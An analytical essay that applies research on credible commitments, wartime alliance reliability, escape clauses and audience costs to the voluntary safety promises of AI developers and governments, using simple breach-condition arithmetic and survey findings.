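# Making AI safety commitments credible: lessons from research on alliances and deterrence

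## What makes a promise credible, and which promises AI developers make

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect its maker to carry out, because the maker will still want to, or have to, when the time comes. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain bargaining, alliances and nuclear deterrence, where a party often has good reason to break its word and no court can stop it. Promises about artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, add safeguards before release and, in some circumstances, stop development. Governments have also made promises to one another about AI. Most of these promises are voluntary, and their makers can withdraw them.

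A promise can be sincere and still not be credible. A chief executive may fully intend to keep a pledge to pause, but two years later face a rival with a better product, impatient investors and a danger that is only probable. The company would then have to give up far more to keep the pledge than it seemed when the pledge was announced. Outsiders can foresee this, so they discount the pledge from the start. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

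### Binding oneself

The classic way to make a promise credible, described by the economist Thomas Schelling in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is to give up some of one's own options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows he would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes a public, enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept his limit or lose the sale.

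Schelling also saw how such devices fail. The seller can find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, so a penalty is binding only if the person who would collect it refuses to waive it. A party that cannot make a bet can stake its reputation instead, but this works only if other people know what it promised and what it did. A party may also find that it has committed itself to the wrong thing. If both sides commit to incompatible positions, neither can give way.

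Reiter (2025) starts from that last drawback in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, and disputes that governments bind themselves in the way Schelling described. He argues that leaders during the Cold War and since have preferred flexible commitments, because a binding one could drag them into a war they would rather avoid. If he is right, AI companies that leave themselves a way out are behaving much as states do, and exits are most likely where keeping the promise could turn out to be a very damaging mistake.

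### Threats, assurances and promises of restraint

Research on deterrence deals mainly with threats, while AI companies mainly promise to hold back. Threats and promises of restraint share a logic, but they differ in ways that affect how far the lessons apply to AI.

A threat is a pledge to do harm if someone else acts in a certain way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that a country that threatens to fight if attacked may only be saying what it would do anyway. A threat is harder to make credible when carrying it out would also hurt the country that made it, as with massive nuclear retaliation for a small encroachment. Once the encroachment has happened, the threat has failed to deter it, and retaliating would only cause damage.

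A threat works only if it comes with an assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes he will be safe if he stops. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply.

Schelling uses "promise" to mean a commitment to the other party in a bargain, which people need whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. He gives the case of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but both men know that the prisoner, once free, would have every reason to go to the police, and neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Companies solve this problem partly through what lawyers call the right to be sued. Schelling notes that without this liability, a firm could not credibly promise to repay a loan.

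A developer's promise not to release a dangerous model is a promise of restraint. Its closest equivalent in diplomacy is reassurance, which Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, sums up as "I mean you no harm". He distinguishes it from coercive assurance (no harm if you comply) and from a promise to defend an ally. A stronger state's threats are more credible, but its assurances are less so, because others fear that it will hurt them even if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise trace the credibility of an assurance to power and to a reputation for restraint. A developer far ahead of its competitors has a somewhat similar problem, since few outsiders could stop it if it changed its mind. The parallel is loose, though, because a company with a comfortable lead can also accept a delay more easily than one that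 is behind.

### Four kinds of cost

Promises are easy to make, so parties who want others to believe them often accept a loss, or the risk of one, to back up their words. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing this. A leader can tie his hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer only if he backs down. Fearon's main example, which he had modelled in 1994, is the audience cost, the penalty that voters or others impose on someone who commits in public and then retreats. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money up front, regardless of what happens later. The usual example is mobilising troops.

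In Fearon's model, leaders can signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, and no leader bluffs with either method because one who meant to back down would not gain enough from the signal to justify sending it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats the difference between Fearon's two methods as the difference between commitment and signalling. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later, whereas a sunk cost can only reveal what he already wants.

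Fearon's two types differ both in when the maker incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the maker does next. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) separates these differences and adds two more types. The maker incurs installment costs in the future whether or not it keeps its word, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. It incurs reducible costs immediately but can offset them later by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but suffers fewer losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe.

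In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the maker pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The maker pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
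| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | The maker recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Most real measures fit more than one row. A testing facility is a sunk cost on the day it opens, but it also needs staff every year, and a company that owns one looks worse if it releases a model untested. The interpretability example is the most doubtful of the four. The research is a reducible cost in Quek's sense only if it earns back more for a developer that keeps its safety promises than for one that drops them, and a model that engineers understand may be just as useful to both.

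Quek also tested how the four kinds of cost affect a threat's credibility to observers, using online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a disputed territory, and that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more credible at level 10, but only the reducible cost did so at level 2. This result is encouraging for schemes in which a company puts up a deposit, but the participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, and X recovered its whole outlay if it followed through. The experiments also measured whether participants believed the threat, not whether X would have had reason to act on it.

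### When a promise is worth keeping

A short inequality captures the incentive to keep a promise. Let g be what a party gains by breaking it, k the penalty if others recognise the breach, and p the chance that they do. A party that looks only to its own interest keeps the promise when

p × k > g

The left side is the expected penalty. The condition leaves out people who keep their word on principle, so it tests whether a promise would be kept without that motive.

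Suppose, for illustration, that a company would gain 10 by releasing a model without the promised safeguards, but would lose 25 through departing customers and staff and trouble with regulators if the breach were recognised. If the chance of recognition is 0.3, the expected penalty is 7.5, so the company breaks its promise. It keeps the promise once the chance exceeds 0.4, the point at which the expected penalty equals the gain. At 0.5, for example, the expected penalty is 12.5.

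Now suppose a rival releases a stronger model, so that holding back means giving up more and g rises to 30. The expected penalty is still 12.5, so the promise is again not credible. Closer monitoring would not be enough, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 25. With p at 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 60.

The chance that a breach will be recognized depends heavily on how the promise is worded. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and never takes a step large enough to count as disobedience. Vague promises erode in the same way. Schelling recommended tying commitments to visible acts, even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because nobody can measure effort.

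Many agreements hold only because cheating once would end a relationship worth more than the immediate gain. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they contribute in many small portions, neither risks more than one portion, and the gain from cheating at any step is small compared with the value of continued cooperation. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about such losses differently from governments, so it is hard to infer from the behaviour of states how much a company would mind losing such a relationship.

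The gain from a breach, g, is the hardest term in the inequality to control, because it can grow after the promise is made. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what such a system would offer. The penalty, k, may also shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and a state that dominated the others would have less to fear from their anger.

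A sunk cost does not affect the company's choice. Suppose the company has already spent an amount s on a testing laboratory. If it keeps its promise, it ends up with −s. If it breaks it, it can expect g − p × k − s. Since s is subtracted in both cases, it cancels out. With s at 8, g at 10 and an expected penalty p × k of 7.5, the company ends up with −8 if it keeps its promise and can expect −5.5 if it breaks it. Breaking the promise therefore leaves it 2.5 better off, the same as if the laboratory had never existed.

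The laboratory can give outsiders information about the company that built it. This works when a sincere company values being trusted more than an insincere one does. Suppose trust is worth 20 to a company that plans to work with a regulator for years, and 12 to one that intends to break its word soon and lose the relationship. A laboratory costing 15 then separates them, since only the first will pay for it. If trust is instead worth 40 to the insincere company, perhaps because it gives the company time to build a commanding lead, the signal stops working, because the insincere company would pay any price the sincere one would. Patell and Guest argue that a state on its way to overwhelming AI power would resemble this second case, since an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm. They extend the argument to installment costs. They also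 point out that intentions change when office-holders do, so a signal that was accurate when sent can go out of date.

Reducible costs do enter the inequality. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets that it recovered by honouring its commitment and forfeited by violating it. If the party loses a deposit D whenever others recognise a breach, the condition becomes p × (k + D) > g. In the example above, with p at 0.5, k at 25 and g at 30, any deposit over 35 restores the promise. The deposit has to grow as g grows, however, and Patell and Guest concede that such schemes lie well outside normal policy. A more drastic course is to make the promise impossible to break, for instance by building only systems that lack the dangerous capability. Others would then have to check that no secret system existed.

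### Promises about AI

AI developers make some promises alone, such as frontier safety frameworks, which are a developer's own published policies on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. They make others jointly, as when sixteen companies pledged to establish such frameworks by the 2025 AI summit in France. Governments also make pledges, through policy statements, votes in international bodies and agreements with one another. A joint pledge has an advantage over a framework that a company adopts alone, because each company loses less by holding back if its competitors really do the same, and this lowers g. For the same reason, one company breaking the pledge can raise g for all the others.

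Many of these promises take an if-then form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, adds that the developer will delay release or further development if Y is not ready. In his detailed example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not even keep the model.

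Deciding whether a model has reached X, the capability threshold, is difficult. Nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could make the weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a competent adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model is competent. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards coming into force when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Each of these steps requires judgement, and if only the developer judges, outsiders have little chance of recognising a breach.

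The 2024 frameworks also differed in how firmly they committed companies to a particular response once a model reached a risk threshold. OpenAI's barred the release of any model that the company still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and further development of any model above "high". Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capability levels but let the company choose the corresponding safeguards case by case. Anthropic's included a commitment to pause, but the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found "only statements of intent" in the third version.

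Karnofsky sees if-then commitments as politically attractive because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can support the same commitment, which requires little beyond testing until such a capability appears. But a company that thinks the capability is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. It would have to give up much more once the capability arrived. A model that can stand in for an expert biologist is probably worth far more than anything the company was selling when it made the promise, and its competitors may be only months behind.

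## Wartime alliances: how often promises are kept and when they are broken

Military alliances provide the longest record of promises that became hard to keep only after governments had made them. A treaty demands little of a state until someone attacks its partner, perhaps decades later and under a different government. Political scientists have used this record to measure alliance reliability, the share of cases in which states did what their treaty required once its conditions were met. Their estimates range from about a quarter to about three quarters, and much of the difference comes from how they read the treaties and which cases they counted.

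### From 27% to 75%

In the first well-known estimate, *Interstate Alliances* (1980), Alan Sabrosky found that allies joined a partner that was fighting about 27% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1965. Randolph Siverson and Joel King asked much the same question that year and arrived at 23%. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports both figures, although one of its footnotes puts Sabrosky's at 20%. If allies really stayed away about three times out of four, it was hard to see why governments negotiated alliances at all.

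*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) looks for the explanation in the terms of the treaties. Many apply only to disputes with particular states or in particular regions, and many do not oblige anyone to fight. Sabrosky's method would count a state that promised to stay neutral, and did, as an ally that failed to fight, even though it kept its promise. Italy in 1914 is a familiar example of an ally whose treaty conditions were not met. Its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive, and the Italian government held that it had no duty to join the war because Austria-Hungary had started it by attacking Serbia.

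To check whether allies kept their promises, researchers need to know what each treaty says. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, built by Leeds and her colleagues, records this for military alliances. Version 5.1 covers agreements signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg, which republishes the data. QoG's entries on *Defensive Obligation*, *Offensive Obligation*, *Neutrality Obligation* and *Non-Aggression Obligation* show how much a treaty's obligations depend on its wording. A treaty can contain several obligations at once.

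| Obligation | What the state promises | How the wording affects the coding |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Active military support if someone attacks a partner's sovereignty or territory | A promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all is enough |
| Offence | Active military support in circumstances other than such an attack | It counts even if the aim is to preserve the status quo |
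| Neutrality | Not to join or help a partner's adversary in a conflict | A general promise to stay out of hostile coalitions is too vague |
| Non-aggression | Not to use force against a partner | A declaration of perpetual friendship is not enough |
| Consultation | To consult or cooperate in a crisis that could lead to war | It creates no duty to fight |

After coding the treaties, researchers go through a list of wars and pick out the participants that had allies. They check whether the war met the treaty's conditions, an event called the casus foederis, and if it did, they compare what the ally did with what it had promised. An ally honours a defence pact by fighting alongside its partner. It honours a neutrality pact by staying out, or by doing more than it promised and fighting alongside its partner. It violates its commitment by fighting against its partner or withholding military help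 it had promised.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that, counted this way, alliances from 1816 to 1944 were reliable 74.5% of the time. Their figure is higher than Sabrosky's only because states had promised less than he assumed.

This matters when scoring promises about AI. A developer that promised to "consider" outside testing, and did consider it, has kept its promise even if no testing followed. A score based on whether companies tested their models would still count this as a failure. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but measuring reliability requires comparing what companies did with what they promised.

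### The fall after 1945

In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann applied the newer method to a longer period, from 1816 to 2003. They found that states honoured only 50% of their commitments, and 41.18% of their defence pacts. States must therefore have kept their other kinds of promise more often, which is not surprising, since a state can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. An AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model also requires restraint, but the developer gives up revenue by keeping it, whereas a neutral state usually avoids the losses of war.

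Storm reports that states honoured 13.95% of their defence alliance commitments after 1945. She counts 59 cases up to 1944 and 43 from 1945 onwards. These figures are consistent with states honouring 42 of the 102 commitments overall, including six of the 43 later ones. That would mean they honoured 36 of the 59 earlier ones, so reliability appears to have fallen from 61% to 14%.

A rate based on six successes can easily change with the coding of a single case. Storm's list of the later cases has 44 entries, one more than her count. One of the six successes on it is the wartime pact between the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which was an offensive alliance. She also notes that a newer version of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War. This would change its alliance with Australia and the United States from a violation to a success, and raise the rate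 from about 14% to 16%.

Many of the cases are also closely related, because each treaty that a war activates is counted separately. Five conflicts account for 19 of the 44 entries. For example, the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 counts as three violations. Another three come from 1961, when several newly independent African states did not fight for France, their former ruler, in its clash with Tunisia over the naval base at Bizerte. The Arab League appears seven times, always as a violator. In the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, the United States had defence commitments to both sides under two regional treaties, so it could not have defended one without fighting the other.

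Large alliances are more likely to fail such a test. In the New Zealand example, the whole alliance counted as a violator because one member was apparently absent. Suppose that each member of an alliance keeps its promise 90% of the time, independently of the others. All members will keep it 81% of the time in an alliance of two, but only 12% of the time in an alliance of twenty. Real allies' choices are not independent, because they watch one another, but the arithmetic shows how a collective promise can score badly even when most members are dependable.

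*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) provides the most recent estimate and takes account of this problem. It measures reliability both by alliance and by individual ally, using several sources of data, and estimates that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially among multilateral alliances, but attributes the lower multilateral figure to a few closely related cases. The two-thirds estimate is a better guide than the 14% figure, although it does not rule out a real decline in reliability.

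Researchers can disagree just as much about how to code individual cases. On 23 August 1958, China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands near its coast that the Nationalist government in Taiwan controlled. Over the next six weeks it fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen and killed 489 soldiers. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan. It supplied missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win a series of air battles, landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells, and escorted supply boats. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and Taiwan kept the islands.

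Berkemeier and Fuhrmann classify this as an American violation. Under the definition they use, a state takes part in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Storm objects that this definition ignores help short of war, even when it succeeds. She is right about this case, although a fixed threshold prevents researchers from excusing states they favour. The treaty required each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", but did not specify how, when or on what scale.

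### What changes before a promise is broken

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) examines why states violate alliances, covering wars up to 1944. Leeds argues that because leaders have something to lose both by making a treaty and by breaking one, they seldom sign an alliance they already expect to violate. She therefore expects most violations to come either from states whose circumstances have changed since they signed or from states that had little to lose by breaking their word.

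The evidence supported both expectations. States were more likely to violate an alliance if their power or their domestic political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies, which Leeds expected to face smaller penalties for a violation, were also more likely to commit one. In the breach condition, a change in power can alter the gain from breaking a promise (g), since a state that has grown stronger may no longer need its ally. A major power faces a smaller penalty (k) if other states would lose too much by shunning it.

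Wartime behavior is only part of the problem, because a state can leave an alliance before it is called on to fight. Italy renounced its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary in May 1915, about three weeks before it declared war on Austria-Hungary. In *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Leeds and Burcu Savun studied alliances that ended early because a member abandoned them. They found this more likely when a member's power or political institutions had changed, or when a member had formed a new alliance with an outsider. *Premature Alliance Termination* also examines changes inside and outside the member states, and it considers renegotiation as an alternative to abandonment. An AI company can similarly rewrite a safety commitment before any model triggers it, and so never formally break it.

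Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, asked whether frequent changes of leader make democracies worse at keeping long-term promises. They collected data that separated new leaders who relied on the same domestic groups as their predecessors from those who brought a different coalition to power. A new supporting coalition made non-democracies more likely to break their alliances, but they found no such effect in democracies. If this carries over to companies, a new chief executive may matter less than a change in the investors or directors the chief executive answers to, particularly where few internal rules constrain the people in charge.

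Scholars disagree about whether democracies are more dependable allies. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch accept that democratic alliances last longer, but deny that this shows democracies are more reliable. States have most reason to formalise a commitment when others would otherwise doubt them, so democracies may sign durable treaties because they need the extra credibility. Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler go further in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, written for IGCC, arguing that reliability depends on a state's strategic surroundings and its opportunities to renege, not on its domestic institutions. This dispute is a reason for caution about Leeds's finding on non-democracies, but it does not affect her finding about changed circumstances.

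The size of the penalty for breaking an alliance is also uncertain. Gibler (2008), discussed in *Previous commitments & future promises*, found that leaders who had violated agreements were less likely to form new alliances. Yet *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, by Neil Narang and Brad LeVeck, starts from the fact that states sometimes ally with partners they know to be unreliable. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that allies may even welcome American disloyalty to another ally if they fear a wider war more than they fear abandonment. He used declassified documents to study five cases involving American allies in Asia and the Pacific.

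Other ties between allies, such as trade, can raise the penalty for breaking a promise. Partners that traded heavily with each other broke fewer of the fixed-term bilateral defence pacts signed between 1945 and 2003. A government that abandons a major trading partner risks losing trade as well as the treaty. An AI company's commitment may likewise be stronger if its customers have written it into their contracts, since the company would lose business by breaking it.

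### Putting promises, and exits, in writing

James Morrow's *Alliances: Why Write Them Down?* (2000) examines what a written treaty adds when circumstances change so often. Two states with an obvious interest in defending each other hardly need a treaty, because everyone already expects them to do so. A treaty is useful when outsiders are unsure. It can create audience costs, meaning that leaders would be penalized at home and abroad for staying out of a war. It can also lead to joint planning and training in peacetime. These cost money, so they signal intent, and they help the allies fight better together, which makes joining a war more attractive.

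A written text also lets governments limit what they promise. Democratic leaders in particular tend to specify conditions under which they must intervene, so that the treaty binds them only in wars they would probably be willing to join. Some treaties let a member stay out even when all the conditions are met. Most American bilateral defence treaties contain the same loose wording as the treaty with Taiwan. American officials wanted that treaty to be vague so that Beijing would fear they would intervene and Taipei would fear they would not, and neither would start a war. But vague wording lowers p, the chance that others will recognise a breach.

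An explicit escape clause, a term that permits departure under stated conditions, can do less damage. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs a trade agreement does not know how hard its domestic industries will press for protection in future. If the agreement is rigid, the government may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break it when that pressure is strong. An escape clause lets the government depart for a while and then return, which makes agreements easier to reach and longer lasting. Rosendorff and Milner insist that using the clause must carry a penalty, because otherwise governments would invoke it whenever it suited them.

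The breach condition shows how large the penalty for using an escape clause should be. Suppose a government expects to lose 12.5 if it cheats (p × k), and would gain 5 by departing from the agreement in a normal year but 20 in a bad one. Without an escape clause, it keeps its promise in normal years and cheats in bad ones. Now add a clause with a penalty of 8 for using it. In a normal year the government still complies, because it would lose 8 to gain 5. In a bad year it uses the clause and comes out 12 ahead, compared with 7.5 if it cheats, and the agreement survives.

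If the government loses only 3 by invoking the clause, it will invoke it every year. If it loses 15, it will cheat in bad years as before. In this example, the loss has to fall between 5 and 12.5, so the loss from invoking a clause can be large only if the penalty for cheating is larger. Competitor clauses, which relax an AI company's safety commitments when rivals do not take similar precautions, can be judged the same way, by how much a company loses when it invokes one.

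The trade model also depends on temporary departures doing limited harm. A government can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it, but it cannot resume an alliance with a country it has left to be conquered. Releasing the weights of a dangerous AI model is more like abandoning the ally, because a company cannot take back the copies that other people have made. An escape clause that allowed such a step might preserve the agreement but fail to prevent the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent.

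International law allows a state to withdraw from a treaty even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause, but only under narrow conditions. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a state may withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use the rule to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if the state caused the change by breaching an international obligation to another party.

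The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the project, arguing that the end of communism, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The court held that these developments had not radically transformed Hungary's remaining obligations, and that the stability of treaties requires courts to accept such a plea only in exceptional cases.

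The changes that Leeds found before violations, such as a shift in power or a new political system, would therefore rarely give a state a legal excuse. If Article 62 applied to companies, it would not help an AI developer drop a commitment because a rival had caught up, since the developer could have foreseen competition when it made the promise. A strict rule like this cannot force anyone to comply, but it makes a breach harder to pass off as a lawful withdrawal, which raises p.

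### Which promises are put to the test

Even a perfectly coded compliance rate can mislead, because states choose which treaties to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. An agreement's depth is best measured by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. A good record with shallow agreements is no evidence that states would keep deeper ones without stronger enforcement.

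Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested a version of this objection using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which commits countries that accept it not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted this commitment were more likely to comply with it. Most of the apparent effect disappeared once von Stein accounted for the conditions that led countries to accept. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a different statistical method, matching countries that accepted the rule with similar countries that did not, and still found an effect. The exchange did not settle the size of the effect, but both sides agreed that comparing signatories with everyone else is not enough to measure it.

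The 74.5% figure therefore does not measure how much treaties change what states do. If 70% of those states would have fought, or stayed out, the same way without a treaty, treaties would account for less than five percentage points of that figure. If only 30% would have, treaties would account for more than forty.

A second selection effect works in the opposite direction, because aggressors usually leave an alliance's members alone if they expect the alliance to hold. An alliance that deters every attack never enters the data. By Storm's count, 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 were tested in war, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003 were. NATO's mutual defence clause does not appear because its members have invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the war data exclude attacks by non-state groups.

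A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Imagine 100 alliances, of which 80 are firm and would hold 95% of the time, while 20 are shaky and would hold 30% of the time. If aggressors tested them all, 82% would hold. Now suppose aggressors can roughly tell them apart, and attack 5% of the firm alliances and half of the shaky ones. Researchers would then observe 14 tests, in which an average of 6.8 alliances would hold. They would report a reliability rate of 49%, although every alliance was as dependable as before.

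Some shaky alliances also never face a war that would test them. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, show with a formal model that the signs of unreliability that provoke disputes also encourage alliance members to make concessions instead of risking war. A state that doubts its ally may concede before fighting starts, so the ally never has to decide whether to keep its promise. The wars that do occur are therefore not a simple sample of the weakest alliances, and adjusting the observed rate of kept promises upwards is not enough to correct it.

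Interpreting a compliance rate requires knowing what the parties would have done without the promises, and how the promises that came due differ from those that did not. Scores of AI companies' voluntary commitments can mislead on both counts, because a company can score well by promising to continue what it already does, and its most demanding promises may concern capabilities that no model has yet reached. Much better evidence comes from cases in which a company had a clear obligation, keeping it had become expensive, and outsiders could see what the company did.

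## Leaders' public threats: what backing down costs

When a government threatens war over a distant dispute, its opponent has good reason to suspect a bluff. One explanation of why such threats sometimes work is audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face if they back down. A company's public promise to test its AI models relies on audience costs too. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that people disapprove of empty threats, but they have much less evidence that this disapproval decides what governments do.

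### How escalation commits a leader

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two states. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A leader who backs down gives up whatever is in dispute and incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

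In a hypothetical dispute over territory, two leaders would each lose 8 by fighting and 3 by conceding, so at the start both would rather concede. One leads a democracy, and each week of confrontation adds 2 to what she would lose by conceding. The other is a dictator, for whom each week adds only 0.5. After three weeks, she would lose 9 by conceding, so she would now rather fight. He would lose only 4.5 and will not prefer war until after the tenth week, so he concedes if he understands her position.

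Escalation also reveals how willing a leader is to fight. Unwilling leaders tend to drop out early, before backing down would do them much political harm, so one who keeps escalating is more likely to follow through. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength and the value of the stakes, where both sides can observe them, have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because leaders took them into account when they decided to enter it. Escalation is dangerous because both sides may commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is.

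How well a public threat works depends on how much the leader would lose by backing down. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that small audience costs encourage bluffing, while large ones can trap a government in a war it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a government's threat has a 60% chance of deterring an attacker. The government keeps something worth 10 if the threat works, and if it fails, gets 0 by conceding or −10 by fighting.

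Suppose a government's threat has a 60% chance of succeeding, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance of being challenged. If fighting would leave it with −10 and backing down with −8, the government bluffs, because it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If backing down would leave it with −12, it would fight if challenged. Threatening is still worthwhile, at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but it now brings a 40% chance of war. The penalty for backing down is most useful when it is large enough to deter bluffing but too small to make the government fight. For example, if fighting would leave the government with −20 and backing down with −18, a bluff has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 18 = −1.2. The government therefore stays silent, and only governments that would carry out their threats make them.

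If breaking a safety promise has few consequences, companies that do not intend to keep it can make it too. But very severe consequences could make a company feel bound to a safeguard that had turned out to be harmful.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs for individual countries by fitting a model to how their disputes unfolded. They found that higher costs make a country more willing to start disputes, because it will stand firm and its opponent will probably give way. But they also found that higher costs led to more peace overall.

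### What the survey experiments measured

Leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff will try not to get caught in one, so there are few historical cases to study. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments instead. He asked Americans to judge a president's response to a foreign country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to intervene and then had not. The United States did not fight in either version, so the difference in approval measures the effect of the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the threat, and the gap grew when he had escalated further before retreating.

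Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, used the same scenario to ask whether people also punish a leader who promises to hold back and then acts. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online, who were younger and better educated than the general population, and randomly divided them into six groups. Two groups read that the president had changed course because of new information about the national interest, and that military experts agreed with him.

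| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president scored 22 points lower when he backed out of a threat than when he stayed out from the start. He scored 12 points lower when he broke a promise to stay out, which Levy and colleagues call backing in, than when he made a threat and followed through.

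Both penalties disappeared when a president cited new information as the reason for backing out. That president was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a similar pattern in 2012. In their experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down citing new information, compared with 33% for one who stayed out from the start, although that difference was not statistically significant.

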